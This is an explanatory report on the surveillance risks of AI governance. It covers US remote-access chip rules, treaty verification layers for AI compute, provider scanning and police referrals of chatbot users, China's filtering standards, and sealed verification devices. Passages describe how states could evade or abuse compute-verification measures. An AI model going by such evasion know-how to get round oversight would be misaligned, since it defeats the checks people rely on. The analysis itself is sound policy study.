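Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

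An interim rule narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority.

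Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch put the number at about 750.

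This threshold measures capacity rather than work done. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule affects much smaller users than the 2023 order's reporting requirement did. Still, 760 chips at $2 an hour each cost more than $36,000 a day, which almost no individual could afford.

#### Who must be identified

The threshold determines who needs a licence, but BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These include checks on whether people or companies connected with restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the data centre's customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already attached KYC conditions to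 sales of certain chips to China.

The new rule also covers access through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing power. A data centre operator can't calculate how much computing power a Chinese group is renting until it knows which subsidiaries and middlemen belong to the group, so even a customer with eight chips may have to answer questions about its owners.

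Most lawyers' accounts describe the restricted group by where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes entities that individuals in restricted countries own or control. If that reading is right, providers will have to look into individuals' circumstances as well as companies'.

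National Law Review calls a refusal to answer a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and says the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use. A data centre that withholds customer details to protect privacy may therefore have trouble buying chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, unless they include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Power and traffic readings can't reliably distinguish exempt systems from those with generative models, so whoever is checking has to trust the customer's description or look inside the workload.

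#### What companies keep and who may see it

Most of the identity records stay with data centres and their suppliers. Under the general export regulations, companies keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS also receives licence applications directly.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents, but only if the exporter or whoever transfers the chips files reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says these reports are monthly.

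Once information reaches BIS, it has the same limited confidentiality as the chip register Congress has considered, so other parts of the government could still use it.

### From a workload total to an identity register

Suppose a government wants to use these records against an opposition newspaper that rents computing power. The table compares the changes it would have to make if it held only anonymous workload totals with those it would need if it held a register of customers.

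| What the government wants to know | Anonymous workload totals | Identity register |
|---|---|---|
| Which provider the newspaper uses | What is collected: providers would have to add names | Nothing: an official searches for the name |
| Which customers have owners in a particular country | What is collected: providers would have to add ownership | Nothing, if the register includes ownership |
| What the newspaper is computing | What is collected: someone would have to read its code or data | The same |

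The second row matters for exiles. For example, an Iranian in Kuala Lumpur might run a small translation company whose investors include relatives in Tehran. The American rule isn't aimed at her, and she rents far too little computing power to need a licence. But the data centre she rents from may now have a file connecting her company to Iran, which could interest an Iranian agent or a hostile local official.

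Anonymous totals hide users' identities only from the regulator. The provider still has its billing records, and a government could order it to match them to the totals. The matching would be quick, but the government would at least need an order, which the provider could contest in a country with independent courts. Anonymity also fails for the largest users, because so few companies can perform 10^26 operations that the regulator could guess who they are from the total alone.

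Some useful checks need no customer data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures could reveal that a data centre has more chips than its operator has declared, without identifying anyone who rents them.

They would not reveal a Chinese company renting through a middleman, so the American rule needs some information about identity. But every supplier may not need a list of customers, because an independent auditor could examine the data centre's files and tell the supplier only whether any restricted company exceeds the threshold. This would be a restriction rather than a removal, since the files would still exist, but fewer people would have copies.

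### Verification between states

Checking compliance with an AI treaty would be harder, because the party under inspection might be a government determined to cheat. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Under the proposed scheme, each state declares how it uses its large clusters. Inspectors check that these declarations are true and that the declared work follows the rules. For example, they might confirm that a model came from the training run the state described and passed the required tests. They also check that the declarations are complete, meaning that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that the state has no hidden ones.

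The threshold formula helps with this accounting. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they could perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the state declares one training run of 6 × 10^24 operations, about 40% of the capacity is unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle or doing work the state concealed. Power meters could help show which, since idle chips use much less electricity.

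Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely. The first two columns below summarise their design, and the third describes what each layer could expose if someone abused it.

| Layer | What inspectors examine | What abuse could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips did | Models, code and data |
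| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, perhaps including traces of users' questions |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether power use matches the declared work, parts of which inspectors repeat | The inputs needed to repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Who made the report |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Their contacts and opinions |
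| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can gather | Potentially anything |

The layers involving staff could start soonest because they need little new technology. Inspectors probably could not rely on the chips, taps and sensors yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until substantial research is done.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also looks for ways to verify agreements between rivals. It discusses narrow-purpose hardware for checking and a data centre that both sides trust, where verification could take place without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Narrow-purpose hardware helps separate verification from repressive use because a device that can perform only one check has to be replaced before it can do anything else,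 while a general-purpose computer would need only new software.

### Whose secrets the safeguards protect

Inspectors might steal a model that cost billions of dollars to train, learn what the inspected state's military uses AI for, or find weaknesses in its data centres that an enemy could later attack. A state that expects any of this will probably not sign the treaty, so Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a central requirement. Their safeguards include limiting inspections to large-scale computing, having both sides vet the taps and sensors, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

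These measures protect governments and companies from foreigners, and they give ordinary citizens some protection too. A high threshold keeps small users out of the system, and a well-designed tap would prevent a foreign inspector from reading citizens' questions to a chatbot. But the tap doesn't stop their own government from reading the same questions at the data centre. The two negotiating governments want to hide information from each other, but neither has the same reason to limit its own access.

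Verification could increase what a government can learn about its citizens. Suppose a treaty requires states to show that a data centre used for inference produced only the outputs it declared. One way to check is to repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. This requires the original inputs, which for a public chatbot are people's conversations. The provider would have to keep some of them at least until the inspection. Even if the jointly trusted data centre revealed nothing to the foreign state, the domestic police could ask the provider for the conversations it had kept.

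A treaty could reduce this danger by exempting public chatbots from repetition, or by choosing the samples at random and requiring providers to delete the inputs soon afterwards. Either change would make it easier to hide forbidden work among ordinary conversations. Negotiators who think only about protecting state secrets may overlook this trade-off, because chatbot users are not parties to the treaty.

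### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows that governments can use an inspection body for other purposes. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It had few resources of its own and relied on experts and equipment from member states, especially the United States.

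By the mid-1990s Iraq was moving documents and materials before inspectors arrived, and UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications to find out how it did this. The eavesdropping served UNSCOM's official purpose, but the security organisations that helped hide the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that could help inspectors find missile components could also help a foreign government locate him.

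In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that, according to his sources, American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The inspectors had already left Iraq shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and they did not return for almost four years.

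The case is strong evidence that a government can take over part of an inspection system without the consent of the body that runs it. The conversion step was a change of equipment and of what it collected, hidden inside a system that Iraq had to accept. The target was a foreign military, so the case shows how an inspectorate can lose control of its tools, but it isn't evidence of an inspectorate helping to repress citizens. It is directly relevant to the design by Baker and colleagues, whose sixth layer is national intelligence. Using intelligence to guide inspectors is less risky than letting intelligence agencies supply their equipment.

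The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and paid their salaries, but UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should expect none in return. These restrictions applied to people, and they were tested only briefly, because UNMOVIC inspected sites in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion.

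The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons lets an inspected state examine the inspectors' equipment when they arrive, a safeguard better suited to finding hidden devices. An AI chip with billions of transistors is much harder to examine than a radio, which is another reason to prefer simple, narrow-purpose devices for AI inspections.

None of these reforms protected Iraqis from their own government. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that the 11 or so people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. An AI treaty that relied on interviews and whistleblowers would put engineers in authoritarian states in a similar position.

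## Scanning what people ask AI systems

Chatbot providers scan people's conversations for misuse and sometimes report a user to the police. The scanning has to cover everyone to find the few who are dangerous, whereas a regulator can exempt small customers from rules about training runs.

### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists four kinds of tool the company uses to find suspicious activity. They differ in how they work and what defines their target.

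| Tool | How it generally works | What defines the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-matching | Reduces a file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known files | A list of fingerprints |
| Blocklist | Looks for particular words, links or accounts | A list of terms |
| Classifier | Gives each message a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold | Labelled examples and the threshold |
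| Reasoning model | Reads the message alongside a written policy and judges whether it breaks the policy | Instructions in ordinary language |

Providers can keep a conversation longer if it is flagged. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but its rules let it keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, has stored customers' prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

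At OpenAI, trained staff then review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or ban the user. Users can appeal a ban, which may extend to their other accounts. A small number of cases go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

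OpenAI had described this practice in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a long post mainly about users in mental distress. The post said reviewers might alert the police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm, but that the company was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were incensed. The April 2026 policy added that the referral criteria are flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

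One case in Florida went from a ChatGPT conversation to a guilty plea. iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT about a breakup and then about plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff. The woman had saved threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

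The police file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a defence lawyer in Brazil has complained of the same omission. His client, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Without the replies, investigators cannot tell whether a violent idea came from the user or the chatbot.

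In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A company may judge carefully which cases to give to one country's police and still have no control over which government receives the file next.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. At the new pace, it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

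Governments also send the companies requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the two companies' periodic reports give the total numbers of these requests.

| Period | Company | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 620 | 146 | 28 |
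| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases where a government asked for conversations, but in only 1 of the 10 emergencies. OpenAI's law-enforcement policy (2025) allows it to disclose data in an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious injury.

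When the police make a government request, they already have a suspect or an account in mind, so they don't need the scanner, but they can get only what the provider has kept. If the provider flags a conversation and stores it for two years, the police have two years to ask for it, whatever the reason for the flag.

Reports of child sexual abuse far outnumber police referrals for violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. OpenAI cautions that several reports may concern the same user or file, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

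Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months, up from 1.45 million in the previous six. Many of the bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous conversations, because the total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 of them, or about 11%. That isn't the error rate for all bans, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

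### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, where she was found dead.

In June 2025, OpenAI's scanner flagged an account on which the Tumbler Ridge shooter had described gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned the account but decided that it showed no imminent and credible risk. After the attack, it discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says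 Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

OpenAI explained its caution in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns. Mint describes another user, a teenager in Texas, who acted out a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. Reviewers had to judge both cases without knowing how they would end.

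Human reviewers can also mistakenly clear a dangerous user. A lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* alleges that OpenAI's system flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that a reviewer then restored it. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault. No court has ruled on the plaintiff's claims.

Tumbler Ridge produced strong pressure for more reporting. Victims' families sued, and British Columbia also sued in California on 21 September 2026, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that the company has told federal ministers it would refer the same account today under its revised protocol. The province's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. A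 week after the province sued, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that session (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

The federal government's main proposal, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and adopt protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. The duties described in CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) concern how a chatbot treats its user, not whether anyone tells the police about that user. The same article reports that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, Osler expects the bill to extend to general-purpose assistants, because it covers systems capable of simulating a relationship with the user even if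 nobody designed them to.

Bruno, a cybersecurity specialist who supports the bill, opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, because this would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a reporting threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. The lawsuits give companies a reason to lower that threshold, since victims of a missed threat have a visible loss to sue over, while someone the police visit by mistake may never learn the reason for the visit.

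### Why most flags are false

Real threats are rare, so even a very accurate scanner will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom one in a million is planning serious violence. Its scanner detects 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

There are 1,200 dangerous users, and the scanner catches 1,200 × 0.99, or about 1,190. It also flags 1.2 billion × 0.001, or about 1.2 million, innocent people. The probability that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore

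P(threat | flag) = 1,190 / (1,190 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand.

Spending ten minutes on each flag would take reviewers about 200,000 hours, a year's work for more than 100 people. If they cleared 99% of the innocent users and recognised 95% of the dangerous ones, they would still refer about 12,000 innocent people to the police, along with 1,130 dangerous ones. They would have to clear more than 99.9% of the innocent users for the two groups to be equal in size.

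The provider could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more real threats. It could also require several warning signs before flagging anyone. That works well if the signs are independent, but they often aren't. A crime novelist may ask about weapons, police response times and the layout of a school in the same week. A refugee describing an attack she survived would also use words that a scanner associates with violence.

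OpenAI makes a few hundred referrals a quarter, so it appears to apply a far stricter standard than these hypothetical reviewers do. But the company has not published the number of flags, the number of people its staff cleared or the outcomes of the referrals. Outsiders need this information to work out how many innocent people it reports.

### Changing the target

The provider's staff can edit every entry in the last column of the first table. A hash-matching program compares fingerprints in the same way whether the listed file shows child abuse or a banned cartoon of the president, so staff could add the cartoon just by changing the settings.

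Reasoning models make it even easier to change what a classifier looks for. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to whatever policy a developer writes. To look for something else, the developer rewrites the policy and doesn't have to retrain the model.

Abelson, Anderson and 12 other specialists in computer security and cryptography made the best-known version of this argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). The paper examines client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer searches its files, usually to find illegal images before encryption hides them. It argues that once every device can search for one kind of material, only policy prevents searches for other kinds. Governments could press for additions to the search list, and owners could not tell what their devices were looking for, because the list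 contains digital fingerprints of images, not the images themselves. Scanning on the device can also reach files that the owner never sent to anyone.

A chatbot provider scans messages that users deliberately send to its servers, so it doesn't intrude on a private device. However, the argument about targets applies equally. A government wouldn't need software on people's phones, since the provider already receives the text.

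Scanning has already expanded to a new subject, though not to dissent. Technology companies had used digital fingerprints for years to find images of child abuse. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints for terrorist propaganda. They extended the method mainly by compiling a new list.

False alarms offer little protection against such a change. Suppose the hypothetical provider looked for users who criticise the government, and 1% of its 1.2 billion users did so. With the same error rates, the scanner would find about 11.9 million critics and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other people. About 91% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.1% in the search for violence, because critics would be far more common than murderers.

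#### Apple's safeguards

In August 2021 Apple proposed the most carefully protected scanner of this kind. As an owner uploaded photographs to iCloud, Apple's storage service, the iPhone would compare them with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple could not read the results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching images and, if they were illegal, report the account to NCMEC.

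The threshold relied on secret sharing, a method of splitting a cryptographic key into pieces. Each match gave Apple one piece. Apple needed 30 pieces to rebuild the key and read the matches, and 29 revealed nothing. This strongly protects people from being flagged by accident. If a person had 20,000 photographs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches would be 0.02. Reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible as long as the errors were independent.

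Apple also tried to protect the list. It would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, and everyone would receive the same list. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list itself, so auditors could detect whether it had been replaced. The company said it would refuse any government demand to add other material.

These protections did not settle the dispute. Researchers soon created two different images with the same fingerprint, which raised the possibility of framing someone. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a letter the following year, it gave a reason close to its critics' objection, saying that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

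Some specialists still think such systems can be safe. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that client-side scanning could work safely in many situations. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer developed cryptographic proofs that outside groups had approved every item on a scanning list, or that a particular lawful image was not on it.

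Audits of this kind make it much harder to change the list secretly, but they don't stop a government from changing it openly by law, since the government can replace the auditors or order them to approve the change. Thresholds don't help either once the list includes political material. If protest photographs were on Apple's list, an activist with 30 of them would reach its threshold.

Conversation classifiers are also harder to audit than lists of images, because an auditor can inspect every image behind a list but can't list every sentence a classifier would flag. An auditor can try test questions, including political ones, and read the instructions given to a reasoning model. These checks are useful as long as the auditor can confirm that the provider is running the version that passed.

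#### The European Union's message-scanning law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse material, including services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read the messages. Opponents called the plan "chat control". The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. Member states did not agree on a position until November 2025, when they backed a version without compulsory scanning.

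Even voluntary scanning of private messages needs an exemption from EU privacy rules. The temporary exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the permanent law was still under negotiation when that year began. The dispute shows that legislatures can resist a scanning mandate. But if scanning stays voluntary, companies can keep doing it, and much of the technology would already be in place if a later parliament wanted to make it compulsory.

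### China's single set of filters

In China, political censorship and ordinary safety testing already share one system. The technical standard TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in early 2024, lists 31 risks that providers of generative AI must control.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
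| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, reputation or privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

The political items don't have their own category. Criticism that damages the country's image is in the same category as terrorism, which almost every government wants chatbots not to promote.

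The same tools cover all 31 risks. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also needs at least 2,000 test questions that together cover every risk. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

Separate tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second sample of acceptable questions on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and culture. To pass both tests, a provider needs a filter that can distinguish approved political discussion from forbidden discussion, because a model that blocked everything that mentions politics would fail the second.

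TC260-003 applies to users' messages as well as the chatbot's answers. A provider is supposed to suspend a user who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, providers that discover users engaging in illegal activity must keep records and report it to the authorities. Because Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, this procedure can catch dissidents as well as people planning bombings.

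The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same five categories. It is formally a recommendation, but providers must pass a security assessment before offering a public chatbot, so ignoring the standard would be risky.

China's system is good evidence that one set of filters can serve both purposes, but weak evidence that a scanner built elsewhere will become political, because the Chinese authorities included political content from the start. The Chinese filter differs from a Western one mostly in its list of targets and the law behind it, and an engineer could change the list much faster than a government could normally change the law.

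### Scanning that keeps less

Some designs would make conversation scanning less useful for repression, but each gives up part of the safety function. For example, a provider could run its classifiers inside sealed hardware that hides conversations from its own staff.

#### Blocking without logging

A filter can refuse a dangerous request and then discard it. Microsoft offers something close to this on Azure, where approved customers can have storage and human review of their prompts turned off while the automatic filters keep running. Microsoft's abuse-monitoring store would then contain none of those customers' prompts if a government later demanded them.

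The loss is serious because no reviewer sees the conversation, so nobody can warn a potential victim. In the Florida case, OpenAI would have had nothing to send to the FBI. OpenAI also notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones, and a filter without memory would miss those risks.

A provider could count blocked requests without keeping their text. OpenAI is moving partly in this direction. It plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence and may pause accounts where this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A count is enough to trigger a pause, but a user who appealed would have no record to show that the filter was wrong.

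Logging can also help expose repression. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the company interpreted the status reports as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A provider that discarded every conversation would have had much less evidence.

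#### Short retention

Deleting conversations after 30 days instead of two years shrinks the stored history by a factor of about 24. A new government could then read only the past month's conversations, but investigators would also lose access to older ones. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the attack, so under a 30-day limit it would have had no messages from that account to give the police afterwards.

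Whether a company can keep its promise to delete conversations also depends on the courts. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. The order could not bring back conversations OpenAI had already destroyed, but OpenAI had to keep new ones until that obligation ended in September.

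#### Aggregate analysis

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system designed to show a provider how people use its chatbot without revealing who they are. It uses Claude to summarise each conversation while leaving out private details, groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group. It discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another automated check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts then see a topic such as "help with job applications" and roughly how common it is.

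Later work applied and strengthened the idea. Anthropic has used Clio since 2025 for its Economic Index, which tracks the jobs for which people use Claude. Google researchers developed a system called Urania, described in *Urania: Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which adds a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, differential privacy requires that for any two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results R,

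P(result in R | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in R | D′).

The smaller ε is, the less any one conversation can affect what analysts see. At ε = 0.1, including a person's conversation could change the probability of a result by at most about 11%. The system limits this effect by adding random noise, which makes its results less precise.

A system that reports only topics shared by a minimum number of people protects ordinary users' privacy, but it will also miss a lone person planning a massacre. Aggregate analysis is better at finding coordinated abuse. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no account looked suspicious on its own. To remove the accounts, staff had to trace the pattern back to them, so the version of the tool they used for enforcement could not have been fully anonymous.

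Anonymous totals can also endanger a group. If a report showed that many people in one factory town were asking how to organise a strike, the government could send in the police without knowing their names.

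## Trusted hardware and cryptography that disclose only an answer

A chatbot provider that deletes conversations protects its users by giving up information it might later need. A sealed device could instead examine everything and show people only its answer. Arms-control researchers have worked on such devices for about thirty years, because nuclear inspectors need to recognise a warhead without learning how to build one.

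### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

A country that has agreed to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. Detailed radiation measurements would help confirm this but would also reveal design secrets. The usual solution is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and gives the inspector only a pass or a fail.

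The United Kingdom and Norway began developing one together in 2007, according to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute. They built two prototypes to a jointly agreed design, each with a gamma-ray detector and a control unit. A green light meant the container held fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and a red light meant it didn't. A joint exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of the real material. In the working test's terms, X was the radiation measurement and Y was a coloured light, which can carry at most one bit.

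Both sides still have to trust the box. The host country may fear that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green on command. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that researchers have struggled to prove that a device has no hidden switches or side channels (unintended ways for information to escape, such as small changes in power use). It found that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable system that was widely accepted.

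Their prototype uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with about 4,200 transistors. Its designers never imagined it would be used in a weapons inspection, so they had little reason to plant a back door for that purpose. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many and too many for anyone to inspect.

#### A comparison that never records the secret

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, avoided much of this problem by leaving out electronics. They compared objects by passing neutrons through each one into detectors that work without a computer. In a real inspection, inspectors would choose a reference warhead, for example from a missile in service, and check whether other warheads matched it.

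Suppose the reference warhead lets n neutrons through to a certain point on the detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that point with a count of N − n, where N is a number that both sides know. The object under inspection then lets through m neutrons, and the inspector reads

(N − n) + m.

If the object matches the reference, it lets through the same number of neutrons (m = n) and the reading is N. For example, if N is 1,000 and n is 300, the host preloads 700 and a genuine warhead adds 300, bringing the total to 1,000. A fake that lets through 450 neutrons would bring it to 1,150. Real counts vary randomly, but a genuine warhead gives the same average at every point, so the inspector sees a blank image.

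A dishonest host could preload a detector so that a fake warhead passes the test. To prevent this, the host prepares several detectors and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods, puts the chance of catching a cheat in a single test at 50% and notes that repeating the test increases confidence. If a cheat has a 50% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing ten independent tests is less than one in a thousand.

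The host must guard the preloaded detectors before the test because they hold a negative of the secret image. Afterwards, nothing needs protecting because nobody has measured the image itself. An information barrier, by contrast, takes the secret measurement and relies on the box to hide it.

Either method is only as reliable as its reference. If the reference warhead is fake, a perfect match proves that the inspected warhead is fake too. Software checks have the same weakness, because a computer can prove that it is running an approved program even if the program should never have been approved.

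### How a sealed computer proves what it is running

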